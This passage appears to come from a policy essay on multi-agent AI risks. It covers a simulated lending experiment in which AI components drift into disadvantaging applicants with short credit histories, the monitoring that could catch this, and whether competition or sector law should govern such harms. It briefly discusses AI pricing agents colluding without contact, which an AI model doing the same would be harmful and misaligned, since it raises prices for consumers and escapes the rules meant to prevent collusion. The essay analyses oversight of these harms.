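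A short test before launch would probably have missed the problem. If the gap had grown evenly, it would have been under 6 points after ten rounds and would have taken about 56 rounds to reach 10. The testers would also have needed to suspect that the shared loss signal mattered. Monitoring doesn't require that foresight, as long as the bank compares the right groups. That would be easy here because the bank knows how long each applicant's credit history is, though it might not know an applicant's ethnicity.

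The experiment did not measure how much extra work the correction would create. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a month and staff take over the 1,000 from the restricted tenth of its components. At ten minutes each, these would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. The simulated monitor also measured the gap exactly and without delay, whereas a real one would sometimes restrict components because of chance variation.

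Loan losses are harder to estimate because the researchers made the two groups equally creditworthy, which a real bank cannot know in advance. If thin-file applicants did default more often, a strict 5-point limit could push the bank into making loans that people couldn't repay. A bank that exceeds the limit should therefore investigate why before it approves more loans.

If the components belonged to 20 separate banks that reacted to the same market-wide signal, each bank could still find the gap in its own approvals, but it couldn't see whether the applicants it refused were getting loans elsewhere. An applicant with little credit history can usually try another lender, but that doesn't help if every lender has become cautious for the same reason. A financial supervisor or a credit bureau could detect this by combining the banks' data.

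### Should competition and sector law deal with this instead?

Nugteren accepts that the AI Act should not cover every interaction risk. Competition law may be better suited to cartel-like behaviour, and energy, healthcare and finance may each need their own rules.

The lending case supports this view. US fair-lending law can apply to the combined effects of a lender's practices, so a bank may face a claim even though every component passed its check. But a short credit history is not itself a protected characteristic, and in April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on effects alone. Still, a financial supervisor already understands default rates and can demand lending records, whereas the AI Office would have to build that expertise.

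Competition law's ban on collusion probably doesn't cover pricing agents that have no contact with one another. But a competition authority has other tools, and the results in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* suggest using them to look more closely at mergers that leave two or three sellers in a market, or at markets where every seller uses the same supplier's pricing agent. A marketplace could go further and ban coordinated pricing in its terms. It could then suspend agents whose pricing looks coordinated, without having to prove an agreement.

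Some harms would remain outside both kinds of law. When thousands of personal agents claim refunds on a mispriced TV, there is no cartel, and no regulator watches all the transactions as a banking supervisor would. Sector regulators also depend on evidence that is better secured through general AI rules. A competition authority examining two pricing agents and a supervisor examining a lending gap both need to know which agent acted, what it had received from others and whether anyone had tested them together. If each sector set its own requirements for recording this information, a company whose agent shops, pays and applies for credit would have to keep three sets of records.
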